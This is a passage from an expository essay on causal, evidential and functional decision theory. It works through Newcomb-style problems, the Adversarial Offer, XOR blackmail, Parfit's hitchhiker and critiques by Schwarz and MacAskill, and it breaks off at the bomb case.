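*U*(Aleppo) = 0.9 − 0.8*x*

*U*(Damascus) = 0.1 + 0.8*x*.

If he is fairly sure he will stay in Damascus, say *x* = 0.2, Aleppo scores 0.74 and Damascus 0.26, so he starts to pack. But once he thinks he will probably leave, say *x* = 0.7, Aleppo scores 0.34 and Damascus 0.66. Whichever city he settles on, the other then looks safer.

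A choice is **ratifiable** if it still looks best by the causal calculation once the agent knows it is making that choice. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is ratifiable and one-boxing is not, because even an agent sure that it will take one box calculates that taking both would pay $1,000 more. In Death in Damascus, neither choice of city is ratifiable.

Some causal theorists respond by treating deliberation as a feedback process. The man works out which option looks better, becomes somewhat more confident that he will take it, revises his beliefs about the book, and calculates again. Under plausible assumptions he reaches an **equilibrium**, where neither option looks better, so he stops revising. Here the equilibrium is *x* = 0.5. If the journey to Aleppo lowers his score by 0.08, the equilibrium moves to *x* = 0.45, where both cities score 0.46.

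At equilibrium the agent has a tie to break. According to Armendt, Frank Arntzenius holds that a rational person must be at equilibrium when he chooses, while Joyce holds that a rational person uses all the free information available, including about his own leanings, which will usually lead him to equilibrium. Armendt requires neither. Deliberation can take time and effort, and he thinks CDT's advice at each moment is correct for the beliefs the agent has at that moment. He says that in practice all three views support the same shortcut for such problems, which is to recognize the pattern and just pick.

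The shortcut works poorly if Death can also predict how the man breaks ties. When he picks, he gives himself an even chance of survival, but once he sees his choice, he must lower that to 10%. A program is in this position whenever its tie-breaking method is part of the code that someone else has read. If the program reasoned causally and learned of the problem before Death wrote the book, it would favour installing a source of randomness that Death could not predict, because that would raise its chance of survival from 10% to 50%.

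Picking looks even worse when one option is safe. In a case from the philosopher Andy Egan, Mary can shoot her rival Alfred. A hit is worth 10 to her, a miss −10, and not shooting 0. She is a trained shot and doubts that she will shoot, but she knows that most people who do shoot have a brain lesion that ruins their aim. If she starts out 80% confident of hitting, shooting has an expected value of 6. If deciding to shoot would lower her confidence to 20%, the expected value would fall to −6. Egan thinks that shooting is plainly irrational and that CDT recommends it. Armendt replies that CDT recommends shooting only on her initial beliefs, and that by the time she expects to miss, it recommends not shooting. This answers the charge that CDT recommends an act she already expects to go badly. But it also means that if she deliberates to equilibrium, CDT rates shooting and not shooting as equally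 good, which many people will find nearly as hard to accept. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, offers another way out of some unstable cases with a safe option, because a causal theory that allows risk aversion can recommend that option.

### Selling boxes to a causal decision theorist

Rachel's defence was that no better outcome was available to her. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore looked for a case where the causal agent pays and loses money, even though it could have walked away without losing any.

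In the Adversarial Offer, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 into each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time. The buyer knows all this but can't randomize in a way that she can't predict. Whichever box he buys has a 25% chance of containing the $3, so it is worth $0.75 on average, and an evidential decision theorist buys nothing because each box costs $1.

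A causal decision theorist calculates with the probabilities he had before choosing. Let *p*₀, *p*₁ and *p*₂ be his probabilities that the seller predicted no purchase, the first box and the second box. The first box contains money with probability *p*₀ + *p*₂ and the second with probability *p*₀ + *p*₁. These add up to 1 + *p*₀, so at least one of them is ½ or more. That box seems worth at least $1.50, and buying it seems to yield a profit of at least $0.50. He buys it and immediately agrees with the seller that it is probably empty.

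A second version makes the loss certain. The seller made her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale if the buyer pays her $0.20. He can't bind himself on Monday to a choice on Tuesday, so he can only predict what he will do. He expects to buy a box and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays the $0.20. Refusing both offers would have cost him nothing. Philosophers call this a Dutch book, a set of deals that are each acceptable to the agent when offered but together are certain to lose money. *Dutch-Booking CDT*, an online note, describes a related scheme in which the agent makes its choice and bets on an outcome in the same act, then gets a second bet immediately afterwards.

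Oesterheld and Conitzer think that this inconsistency is worse than the one in Newcomb's problem. There, a causal theorist can point to the predictor's examination of the agent, which separates the two answers. No such event happens between Monday and Tuesday, because the seller made her prediction before either choice. The buyer's answer changes only because he treats a choice he is making now differently from one he will make tomorrow.

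Being unpredictable would protect the buyer only if he were completely unpredictable. A seller who is right only 55% of the time can lower the amount she puts in a box from $3 to $2.10. At least one box still seems worth $1.05 or more to the buyer, while she pays out $0.945 on average for each dollar she takes. People probably can't be that unpredictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors against human visitors and, as of October 2020, had a reported record of 61% more wins than losses over some 2.2 million rounds. A deterministic program can't be unpredictable at all to a seller who has its code.

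Tossing a coin to choose a box would help the buyer, but ordinary CDT never requires him to do so, and a seller who predicts the toss could leave both boxes empty. Requiring his choice to be ratifiable doesn't rescue him either. Without a coin, no choice is ratifiable, because if he knows he will buy one box, the other looks better, and if he knows he will buy neither, both are probably full. With an unpredictable coin, a fifty-fifty choice between the boxes is ratifiable and makes money. But if the seller leaves both boxes empty whenever she predicts a coin toss, he again has no ratifiable choice.

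In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz rejects the calculation that leads to the purchase. The CDT he prefers permits an option only if it looks best at the time of choice, and neither buying a box nor buying nothing does. The agent should therefore stay undecided. If the seller can't foresee how the indecision will end, the agent makes a profit on average, refuses to pay the $0.20 and does better than the evidential decision theorist. Schwarz accepts that this fails if the seller can foresee the outcome. There is then no stable state, and he is inclined to say either that buying nothing is still better or that rationality has no advice to give. If the agent expects to foolishly buy a box, paying $0.20 to avoid doing so seems acceptable to Schwarz. He doesn't think this means CDT permits a sure loss, because in his view it never permitted the purchase.

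This is a good reply for people who have some privacy about how they make decisions, but it fails for a program whose code the seller can run. Schwarz says elsewhere that he wants decision theory to provide instructions for building an ideal agent, which should cover cases where no option is ratifiable. In his variant of Death in Damascus, Death predicts the man's choice correctly only 60% of the time, but Death's sister kills anyone who ends up unsure what to do. The man shouldn't deliberate until he is uncertain, even though neither city is ratifiable.

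Oesterheld and Conitzer discuss two repairs that keep two-boxing. In one, a buyer who can't settle on one set of probabilities considers several and judges each option by the set that makes it look worst. Each box is probably empty under at least one set, so he buys neither. In Newcomb's problem he still takes both boxes, because that is better than taking one under every set. They think this repair is worth pursuing, though it replaces the expected-utility formula.

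The other repair is to follow, at every later stage, the plan a CDT agent would have committed to before the first decision. A buyer who does this never pays the $0.20. But it is difficult to decide where a problem begins. Under this rule, someone who chooses on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, is scanned by the predictor on Friday and faces the boxes on Saturday will take one box. Without the peppermint choice, his first decision comes after the scan, and he takes both.

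Self-modification gives a program much the same repair, and the result again depends on when the program rewrites itself. If it can do so on Monday, it needn't pay the $0.20. But the seller made her prediction on Sunday, so the program, calculating causally on Monday, installs a rule that buys whichever box seems fuller, and it loses $0.25 on average. A program that can rewrite itself on Saturday, before the prediction, installs a rule that buys nothing, because a rule that bought a box would cause the seller to leave that box empty three times out of four.

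## Evidential decision theory and the commitments it would want

An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) buys nothing from the seller in the Adversarial Offer, because it treats its own choice as evidence about where she put the money. Richard Jeffrey gave the theory its standard form in *The Logic of Decision*. The value of an act *A* is

*V*(*A*) = Σ *P*(*O* | *A*) × *V*(*O*)

*V* applies to both acts and outcomes because Jeffrey treats both as propositions, which an agent could be glad or sorry to learn.

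Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, trace the disagreement between evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) to facts that the act can't affect, such as what is already in the opaque box in Newcomb's problem. CDT weights these facts by their unconditional probability, while EDT weights them by their probability given the act. EDT therefore recommends taking only the opaque box.

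The formula leaves an act's value undefined if the agent is certain it won't perform that act, because a probability conditional on an impossible event is undefined. Near-certainty causes trouble too. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) shows this with a choice between $1 and $100. Very rarely, a cosmic ray makes the agent do the opposite of what it otherwise would, and the agent then needs a $1,000 check-up. Suppose the agent is almost sure that it will take the $1. It would then take the $100 only if a ray had struck, so EDT values the $100 at $100 − $1,000 = −$900. The agent takes the $1, which confirms its belief. An agent that began almost sure of taking the $100 would take the $100 by the same reasoning. What EDT recommends can therefore depend on what the agent already expects to do.

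### Chewing gum and throat abscesses

In the standard counterexample to EDT, one cause produces both a habit and a disease. Many philosophers use a lesion that makes people enjoy smoking and gives them cancer. Yudkowsky prefers his own example, a gene that leads to both gum-chewing and throat abscesses, because smoking does cause cancer and readers may find that hard to set aside. In his example, gum also slightly protects people who lack the gene.

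| | Chews gum | Doesn't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 89% die | 99% die |
| Lacks the gene | 8% die | 11% die |

He also says that 90% of chewers die, compared with 10% of non-chewers, but these figures can't come from his table. The death rate among chewers is a weighted average of 89% and 8%, so it can't be above 89%. Similarly, the rate among non-chewers can't be below 11%.

Suppose instead that half the population has the gene, and that 90% of people with it chew gum, compared with 10% of people without it. Then 90% of chewers and 10% of non-chewers have the gene, and the death rates are

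chewers: (0.9 × 89%) + (0.1 × 8%) = 80.9%

non-chewers: (0.1 × 99%) + (0.9 × 11%) = 19.8%.

EDT uses these rates and recommends avoiding gum. CDT keeps the probability of having the gene at 50% for both options, which gives a 48.5% risk of death with gum and 55% without, so it recommends chewing. CDT's advice looks better here, because giving up gum makes a person more likely to die whether or not they have the gene. David Lewis's 1981 complaint that EDT recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news" was about Newcomb's problem, but it fits the gum case better.

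Yudkowsky and Soares nevertheless think that such cases are unfair to EDT. If everybody followed EDT, nobody would smoke in the lesion case, so smoking could not be correlated with the lesion. The statistics must therefore come from people who decide differently, and the agent must not know this. The agent must also be unsure of its own desires, since the lesion works by making people like smoking. They recommend that philosophers stop using the example.

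### Newcomb's Soda

In Newcomb's Soda, another of Yudkowsky's problems, the common cause occurs late enough that an EDT agent can compare choosing before it with choosing after it.

In a clinical trial, each subject drinks either Chocolate Soda or Vanilla Soda, chosen at random with equal probability, without knowing which. Each soda creates a strong but unconscious desire for ice cream of the same flavour. Subjects then choose between chocolate and vanilla ice cream. Everyone who drank the Chocolate Soda later receives $1,000,000, and everyone who eats vanilla ice cream receives $1,000. Among earlier subjects, 90% of those who chose chocolate ice cream had drunk the Chocolate Soda, and 90% of those who chose vanilla had drunk the Vanilla Soda.

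| | Chocolate ice cream | Vanilla ice cream |
|---|---|---|
| EDT's value when choosing, after the soda | 0.9 × 1,000,000 = $900,000 | (0.1 × 1,000,000) + 1,000 = $101,000 |
| EDT's value for a commitment made before the soda | 0.5 × 1,000,000 = $500,000 | (0.5 × 1,000,000) + 1,000 = $501,000 |

After drinking, the agent's choice is evidence about which soda it drank, so EDT chooses chocolate. A commitment made before drinking is not evidence about which soda the random procedure will assign, so EDT would rather commit to vanilla. It would pay up to $1,000 to bind itself. An EDT program that can edit its own code will therefore do so before the trial, so that it later chooses vanilla. The gain is small compared with the $999,000 that a CDT program can get by rewriting itself before Newcomb's predictor scans it, but it is enough to make EDT reflectively inconsistent on this problem.

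A defender of EDT could say that the two answers don't conflict, because choosing vanilla is bad news only after the agent drinks the soda. Yudkowsky replies that the agent receives the same sum for eating vanilla no matter when it made the decision. He compares this defence to the causal theorist's claim that one-boxing has different effects before and after the prediction, and argues that anyone who rejects one defence should reject the other.

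An EDT agent doesn't always rewrite itself where a CDT agent would. In the earlier example with perfect predictors on Sunday and Tuesday, the rule that a CDT agent installs on Monday makes an exception for the Sunday predictor's boxes, where it takes both. An EDT agent treats Monday's edit as evidence of what the Sunday predictor foresaw. It values a rule of one-boxing in both games at $2,000,000 and a rule with the exception at $1,001,000, so it leaves out the exception. An EDT agent has a reason to edit itself only when the edit and the later act would be evidence of different things.

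Newcomb's Soda shares a weakness with the smoking case. If a program would choose chocolate after either soda, its choice is no evidence of which one it drank, whatever happened to earlier subjects. EDT values chocolate at $900,000 only if the agent believes that the soda has a hidden influence on its own choice too. This may well be true of people, and it would be true of a program if, for example, somebody had randomly altered a part of its code that it couldn't inspect.

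Yudkowsky put both problems to four friends who hadn't heard of Newcomb's problem. All four settled on vanilla, one after first saying chocolate, and three took one box. Four people are far too few to establish how people generally choose, but neither EDT nor CDT recommends choosing both vanilla and one box, as three of them did.

### Paying not to look

EDT is also unstable when the agent can learn, before acting, the fact that its act would otherwise have been evidence for. In Gary Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts in the million only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind after seeing both boxes full.

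Once an EDT agent sees the million, taking both boxes is no longer evidence that the million is missing. EDT values two-boxing at $1,001,000 and one-boxing at $1,000,000, so the agent takes both. A reliable predictor will have foreseen this, so the agent will almost always find the million missing. Parfit's hitchhiker has the same problem if he follows EDT, because once he is home, paying the driver is evidence only that he will have less money.

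Isaacs and Levinstein describe a case, Optional Newcomb, in which an EDT agent pays to stay ignorant. The experimenters will reveal what is in the opaque box unless the agent gives them $1, and the predictor has filled the box only if it expects the agent to end up one-boxing. The agent will take both boxes if it looks, whatever it sees, and only one if it doesn't. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the expected value under EDT is $11,000 for looking and $990,000 for not looking, so the agent would pay up to $979,000 to avoid looking. A CDT agent wouldn't pay anything, because it takes both boxes either way.

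Economists usually assume that free information can't be expected to harm a rational agent, since the agent could always ignore it. An EDT agent can't ignore what it has seen. Isaacs and Levinstein think this is less damaging than it first appears, because the payment does buy something. It prevents a later choice that the agent already considers a mistake. The agent would rather keep its dollar and commit itself to one-boxing whatever it sees, and a program that can edit its own code may be able to do so. (Updateless decision theory makes choosing before observing its general rule.)

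Information can also cost an EDT agent money in an ordinary bet. *Why ain'cha rich?*, a post by Wolfgang Schwarz, discusses an example from Frank Arntzenius in which the Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Backing the Yankees therefore earns $0.70 on average, and backing the Red Sox loses $0.70. But suppose a perfect predictor tells the agent beforehand whether it will win its bet. A winning bet on the Red Sox pays more than a winning bet on the Yankees, and a losing one costs less, so the EDT agent backs the Red Sox whichever it is told. It then loses money on average, although it would have backed the Yankees without the prediction.

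### Paying for good news

Soares and Fallenstein devised a case in which someone can exploit an EDT agent's preference for good news. An AI that trades shares thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher knows whether the scandal is real and can predict the AI perfectly from its source code. He sends the AI a message asking for $100 million if and only if either there is no scandal and the AI will pay, or there is a scandal and the AI won't pay. The message explains all this.

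Given that the message has arrived, paying means there is no scandal and refusing means there is one. An AI using EDT therefore pays, because it prefers losing $100 million to losing $150 million. But paying does not prevent a scandal. It only makes the AI the kind of program that receives the message when there is no scandal. On average, programs that pay lose (0.996 × 100) + (0.004 × 150) = $100.2 million, while programs that refuse lose 0.004 × 150 = $0.6 million. Before any message arrives, an AI using EDT would itself favour installing a rule against paying.

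Later versions replace the scandal with termites. The case is now usually called XOR blackmail, after the logical term for "exactly one of these is true". LessWrong's *termite dilemma* records Yudkowsky's objection that this isn't blackmail in the normal sense, since the sender doesn't threaten to cause the damage.

Isaacs and Levinstein wanted a case without an exotic predictor, in which the agent's payment gets him only a more optimistic belief. John's captors have tossed a coin and will torture him if it landed tails. In each of two rounds, a light signals the result with 90% reliability, red for tails and green for heads. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to ensure that any later light is also red. His captors erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he will make the same choice every time he sees red. He now sees a red light.

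If he is someone who doesn't pay, he should think he has a 90% chance of being tortured. If he is someone who pays, this may be the second round, and the light may be red only because he rigged it. The red light is then weaker evidence of tails, so his probability of torture falls to somewhere between 50% and 90%. Under EDT, he should pay if he cares enough about the difference. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that this result fails on one disputed view about how to reason after memory loss, because on that view paying would not make torture seem less likely.

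### Knowing one's own urges

Some evidentialists argue that a sophisticated EDT agent would chew the gum. Their argument, the tickle defence, is that the gene can make someone chew only by giving her an urge, or "tickle", to do so. Once she notices the urge, chewing gives her no further evidence that she has the gene. If she infers from the urge that she has the gene, she compares an 89% risk of death with gum to a 99% risk without. If she infers from the lack of an urge that she doesn't have it, she compares 8% to 11%. EDT recommends chewing in both cases.

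The tickle defense doesn't help if the urge is unconscious, as in Newcomb's Soda. Ellery Eells proposed a more general version in the early 1980s. He assumed that a common cause can influence a rational agent's choice only through her beliefs and desires. If she knows what these are, she learns nothing more about the cause from her choice. This knowledge is called a metatickle. An agent who can't observe her desires directly can make a tentative decision, treat it as evidence about herself, and then reconsider.

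Neal points out that a lesion could also affect which decision theory an agent uses. Knowing her beliefs and desires would then not be enough to break the correlation. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) adds the agent's decision theory to the causal diagram of the smoking case as a separate variable, and explicitly assumes that the lesion doesn't affect it. Neal also discusses the reply that someone who can feel the tickle isn't in a real smoking lesion case, so her decision to smoke does little to defend EDT.

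If the metatickle argument succeeds, EDT recommends taking both boxes. Newcomb's predictor must rely on something about the agent. If this affects her choice only through beliefs and desires that she knows she has, then taking one box gives her no further evidence that the million is there. Eells accepted this conclusion. As Yudkowsky notes, most decision theorists at the time thought two-boxing was rational, so they counted this result in the defence's favour. Yudkowsky wanted a theory that recommends both chewing gum and taking one box, and he found no principled reason to use the tickle defence in one problem but not the other.

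The defence therefore replaces one reason for self-modification with another. An agent whose metatickle makes it choose vanilla after the soda no longer needs to commit to vanilla beforehand. But if the same reasoning makes it take both boxes from Newcomb's predictor, then, like a CDT agent, it has good reason to turn itself into a one-boxer before the predictor examines it. The defence doesn't help with XOR blackmail, where an agent with perfect knowledge of its beliefs and desires still pays because receiving the message makes paying evidence that there is no scandal.

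### Getting stuck between one box and two

Brian Skyrms raised a different objection, which applies even if Eells is right about self-knowledge. He asked how an agent would arrive at a metatickle by deliberating, and found that the deliberation could stop too early. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger (2023) explains the problem and offers a repair.

Let *x* be the agent's probability that she will take both boxes. Let *a* be her probability that the million is there if she takes one box, and *b* her probability that it is there if she takes both. EDT's values are

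*V*(one box) = 1,000,000*a*

*V*(two boxes) = 1,000,000*b* + 1,000.

One-boxing is better when *a* − *b* is more than 0.001, and two-boxing is better when it is less. Skyrms assumed that *x* rises whenever two-boxing has the higher value and falls whenever one-boxing does. To represent the metatickle, he also assumed that the gap between *a* and *b* shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain of either choice.

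Suppose that the gap is 3.2*x*(1 − *x*). When she is undecided, it is 0.8, as with a predictor that is right 90% of the time. One-boxing then looks far better, so *x* falls. As she becomes surer that she will take one box, the gap shrinks, and at *x* ≈ 0.0003 it is only 0.001, which makes the two options equal in value. If *x* fell any further, two-boxing would look better and *x* would rise again, so she stays there, about 99.97% sure of one-boxing. She ends up certain of two-boxing only if she started out more than about 99.97% sure of it. Under CDT, one-boxing is wrong, while this agent rates the two options as equally good, so the metatickle has not brought the two theories into agreement.

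Eells responded by adding a sense of urgency that pushes the agent out of indecision. Huttegger objects that this makes the result depend on something other than her beliefs and desires, which amounts to a new decision theory. He instead drops the assumption that the gap between *a* and *b* closes only as she becomes certain of what she will do. In his model, *a* and *b* move towards each other throughout deliberation because she keeps learning about her own attitudes, and once they are equal they stay equal.

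The agent may still lean towards one box at first. With *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.1, EDT values one-boxing at $900,000 and two-boxing at $101,000. But she no longer stops at a tie. She continues to learn, and by the time *a* = 0.5002 and *b* = 0.4998, one-boxing is worth $500,200 and two-boxing $500,800. She then favours two-boxing and eventually becomes certain that she will take both boxes. Huttegger shows that this happens in a wide range of models. But *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan 2023) applies the same repair to the man fleeing Death and finds that it doesn't lead him to a settled choice.

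Lewis had already objected that the tickle defence covers only agents who know themselves perfectly, and that decision theory should also guide agents who don't. Huttegger replies that he is comparing the best versions of EDT and CDT, and that any theory works badly for an agent who can't supply the beliefs and desires it needs. But he accepts that the two theories can still recommend different choices. His repair works when an agent acts with what he calls integrity, which means her choice depends only on her beliefs, her desires and a decision rule she endorses. If she thinks the predictor knows something about how she decides that she can't discover by deliberating, the two theories may never come to agree, and she may take one box.

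With $1,000 in one box and a possible $1,000,000 in the other, this exception is large, because EDT still one-boxes if the $1,000,000 is just over a tenth of a percentage point more probable given one-boxing than given two-boxing. A program might know all its beliefs and goals and still not know which choice they lead to until it finishes its calculation. A predictor who has already run a copy does know, so the program's choice can remain evidence about the box even when the program has full access to its own urges and beliefs.

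## Functional decision theory: choosing the output of one's own algorithm

If a predictor has run a copy of a program, its prediction matches the program's choice because both come from the same calculation. Evidential decision theory (EDT) counts the match whatever the reason for it, while causal decision theory (CDT) leaves it out. Whether functional decision theory (FDT) counts a match depends on the reason for it. An FDT agent works out what would follow from each possible output of its decision algorithm, including the consequences for copies of the algorithm and for accurate predictions of it.

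### A node for the algorithm's output

FDT grew out of timeless decision theory (TDT). Yudkowsky's 2009 outline, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, describes two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both about to multiply 123 by 456. An observer knows the exact physical state of each but hasn't worked out the answer herself. If she learns that the calculator on Mars shows 56,088, she will conclude that the one on Venus does too, though no signal has passed between them. A standard causal diagram wrongly treats the two displays as independent once she knows how both machines started. Yudkowsky fixes this by adding a node for the answer to the multiplication, with an arrow to each display.

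An agent's choice is also the answer to a calculation, so TDT adds a node for that as well. Newcomb's problem then has two chains of arrows:

algorithm's output → act → payoff

algorithm's output → prediction → contents of the opaque box → payoff

A CDT agent evaluates one-boxing by setting the act to "one box", cutting the arrow into it and recalculating everything downstream. The prediction isn't downstream of the act, so it stays the same. A TDT agent instead sets the output of its algorithm, which changes both the act and the prediction.

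In 2017, Yudkowsky and Soares gave FDT this formula:

FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = argmaxₐ E(*V* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*))

*P* stands for the agent's probabilities, *G* for its diagram of what depends on what, and *x* for what it has observed. *V* is the value of the outcome, and E(*V*) is its probability-weighted average. The "do" operator sets a node to the action *a*, recalculates everything that depends on it and leaves the rest unchanged. "Argmaxₐ" picks the action that gives the highest result. FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) on the left is the action that the finished calculation selects, while on the right it is a node in the agent's model whose value the agent doesn't yet know.

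A CDT agent drops every possibility that its observations rule out, then compares its actions. An FDT agent instead has a separate node for each observation it might make, and it uses its actual observation only to choose which node to set. It can therefore give weight to situations it knows it isn't in. TDT's formula had no way to do this, since it evaluated each output given everything else about the universe.

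All three theories give the same advice when everything correlated with an act is an effect of the act.

### Newcomb's problem and the gum

Suppose Newcomb's predictor is right 99% of the time. Setting the output to "one box" gives a 0.99 probability that the million is in the box, and setting it to "two boxes" gives a probability of 0.01. The expected payoffs are $990,000 and $11,000, so the FDT agent takes one box.

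EDT produces the same figures as FDT, but the two theories differ on chewing gum. In the example where half the population has the harmful gene, the FDT agent's diagram has an arrow from its algorithm to the chewing but none to the gene. The probability of having the gene therefore stays at 50% for either output, as it does under CDT, and the agent chews because the gum gives slight protection. Yudkowsky had wanted a single theory that produced this pair of verdicts.

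FDT gives an agent no reason to switch to two boxes for the extra $1,000, even when it knows it will take one box and is therefore 99% sure that the million is there. To evaluate taking both boxes, the agent has to set its algorithm's output to "two boxes", which changes the prediction too. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that this involves no belief in signals travelling back in time. They think the CDT agent imagines something absurd when it considers a different act from an unchanged algorithm, and they compare this to imagining a working calculator that shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048.

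Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), denies that causal theorists have to imagine any such thing. They can suppose that the algorithm outputs "one box" and that the predictor, who has been wrong before, was wrong this time. That seems right for a fallible predictor. It is harder to defend for a perfect one, because supposing an error then contradicts the description of the problem.

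### Playing against a copy

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, let each player get 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator loses 1. (Soares and Fallenstein's example is the same game with a point added to every payoff.)

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1 | −1 |
| Defect | 2 | 0 |

A CDT agent defects even against an exact copy of itself, so both get 0. An FDT agent's diagram has arrows from its algorithm to both players' acts. Each copy gets 1 if the algorithm outputs "cooperate" and 0 if it outputs "defect", so both cooperate.

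An agent that relies on correlation alone needs to know how often the other player does the same as it does. Let this matching rate be *m*, whichever option the agent takes. The averages are then

cooperate: *m* − (1 − *m*) = 2*m* − 1

defect: 2(1 − *m*) = 2 − 2*m*.

Cooperating is better when the matching rate *m* is above ¾. At 80%, cooperating averages 0.6, while defecting averages 0.4.

An FDT agent does this calculation only if the matching comes from its algorithm. Suppose it thinks the other player is an exact copy with probability *c*, and otherwise a stranger whose choice is independent of its own. Cooperating gains a point if the player is a copy and loses a point if it is a stranger, so the agent cooperates when *c* is above ½. If strangers cooperate half the time, an even chance of meeting a copy produces a matching rate of ¾, so the two thresholds agree. *Functional Decision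 Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) finds that, in a rescaled version of the game, an FDT agent cooperates with an imperfect twin that matches it 80% of the time. The FDT agent defects against a CDT agent, because nothing it outputs would make that agent cooperate.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

In the two examples so far, EDT agrees with FDT: it recommends taking one box and cooperating with a copy. In Parfit's hitchhiker, FDT disagrees with both EDT and CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares put the cost of dying in the desert at $1,000,000 and the price of the ride at $1,000, payable in the city. The driver can tell with 99% accuracy whether the hitchhiker will pay.

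| | Choice in the city | Chance of rescue | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Refuses | 1% | −$990,000 |
| EDT | Refuses | 1% | −$990,000 |
| FDT | Pays | 99% | −$10,990 |

Once in the city, a CDT or EDT agent sees nothing to gain by paying. It can foresee this in the desert, and the driver can usually see it too.

An FDT agent in the city sets the node for what its algorithm outputs in the city. That node has an arrow to the payment and another to the driver's earlier judgement. If the output is "pay", the agent has a 99% chance of losing $1,000 and a 1% chance of dying, which makes an average loss of $10,990. If it is "refuse", the agent has a 99% chance of dying. So it pays, although it can see that it is no longer in the desert. The driver doesn't have to be so perceptive, either. With these sums, paying is the better output whenever she is right more than about 50.03% of the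 time. (The same reasoning makes an FDT agent leave the $1,000 behind when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and full.)

A CDT agent in the desert would pay up to $979,010 for a device that forced it to pay the driver later. An FDT agent has no use for the device because it would pay the driver anyway. Likewise, it already follows the rule it would bind itself to before meeting Newcomb's predictor or playing against a copy of itself. Topper calls this "costless commitment". It depends on the other party being able to see how the agent decides. If the driver ignored faces and trusted only signed contracts, an FDT agent would need a contract too.

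Yudkowsky and Soares say that, so far as they know, an FDT agent would never want to replace its procedure on a fair problem. They don't offer a proof, and a reader had already found a difficulty for TDT in 2009. In the reader's example, an agent submits a program to join two TDT programs, and the three meet in pairs to play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 6 and a lone cooperator gets 0. The TDT programs can read the submitted program's code but can't tell which opponent they have drawn. If the submitted program runs CDT, each TDT program calculates that cooperating will average 2.5, because half the time it will meet its twin, while defecting will yield 1. The TDT programs therefore cooperate, and the CDT program gets 6 against them, where a third TDT program would get only 5. Even a TDT agent should therefore submit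 a CDT program. Yudkowsky replied that the case lies outside the class he had in mind, because the other programs respond to how the agent's choice depends on theirs as well as to the choice itself. His claim survives in a narrower form, but programs that read each other's code could easily end up in such a game.

### The blackmailer who has already written

Schwarz wrote *On Functional Decision Theory* after refereeing Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal. In his example, a blackmailer will reveal a secret that would ruin the victim unless the victim pays $1. The blackmailer is extremely good, though not perfect, at predicting who will pay, and the victim is certain he will never face anything like this again. Schwarz thinks the victim should obviously pay, but under FDT he should refuse, because people who would refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz asks how that is even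 relevant, since the victim can no longer choose not to be blackmailed.

A similar case in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper shows how accurate the blackmailer has to be. In that case, exposure costs $1,000,000 and buying silence costs $1,000. If the blackmailer approaches everyone who would pay and, by mistake, 0.09% of those who wouldn't, payers lose $1,000 each and refusers lose $900 on average. An FDT agent therefore refuses, even after receiving the letter. It would pay if the error rate rose above 0.1%. In Schwarz's case, with ruin also worth $1,000,000, FDT recommends refusing only if the blackmailer wrongly approaches fewer than one refuser in a million. Few real blackmailers are that accurate, but a thought experiment like Schwarz's can legitimately assume one.

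A LessWrong user, dxu, replied that the person reading the letter may be only a hypothetical victim in the blackmailer's calculations, and that his decision determines whether he is hypothetical or real. If he would refuse, the situation probably never arises. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical.

They also disagree about how to judge decision theories. Schwarz accepts that FDT agents attract fewer blackmailers, and that an engineer who wanted an agent to do well over its lifetime should take this into account. But between two agents who have both received the letter, the one that pays does better. He prefers to compare theories across decision problems regardless of how the agents got into them, though he admits he can't prove this is the right test. Lifetime performance is the relevant test for someone choosing a program's code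 in advance, but it doesn't follow that it is the right test for a person who has already opened the letter.

Schwarz also suggests changing what a CDT agent cares about to get the benefits of FDT. If the agent is proud enough to prefer ruin to submission, it will refuse blackmail, and if it cares about its twin's prison sentence as much as its own, it will cooperate. This would work, but it changes the agent's goals, which is a serious drawback for a designer who wants to preserve particular ones. The agent would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Schwarz doesn't mind, because such situations practically never arise in worlds like ours, though they may arise more often for programs that other people can copy.

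Schwarz's strangest case is about having children. A man knows that becoming a father would make his life miserable, and he has reason to think that his own father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So under FDT he should have children, while a CDT agent stays childless and is happier. One commenter argued that the story is inconsistent because every ancestor would have had to reason the same way, but Schwarz had not assumed that the father's choice was certain to match the son's. The case involves no predictor, yet the FDT agent makes himself miserable for the sake of his own birth, which has already happened.

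### The bomb in the left-hand box

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill 2019) presents a case with higher stakes. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100 to take. The left-hand box is free but contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent and put the bomb in the left-hand box only if she expected the agent to take the right-hand one. She left a note saying that she did expect this. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions, and the agent is the last person in the universe, so the choice can't affect anyone else.

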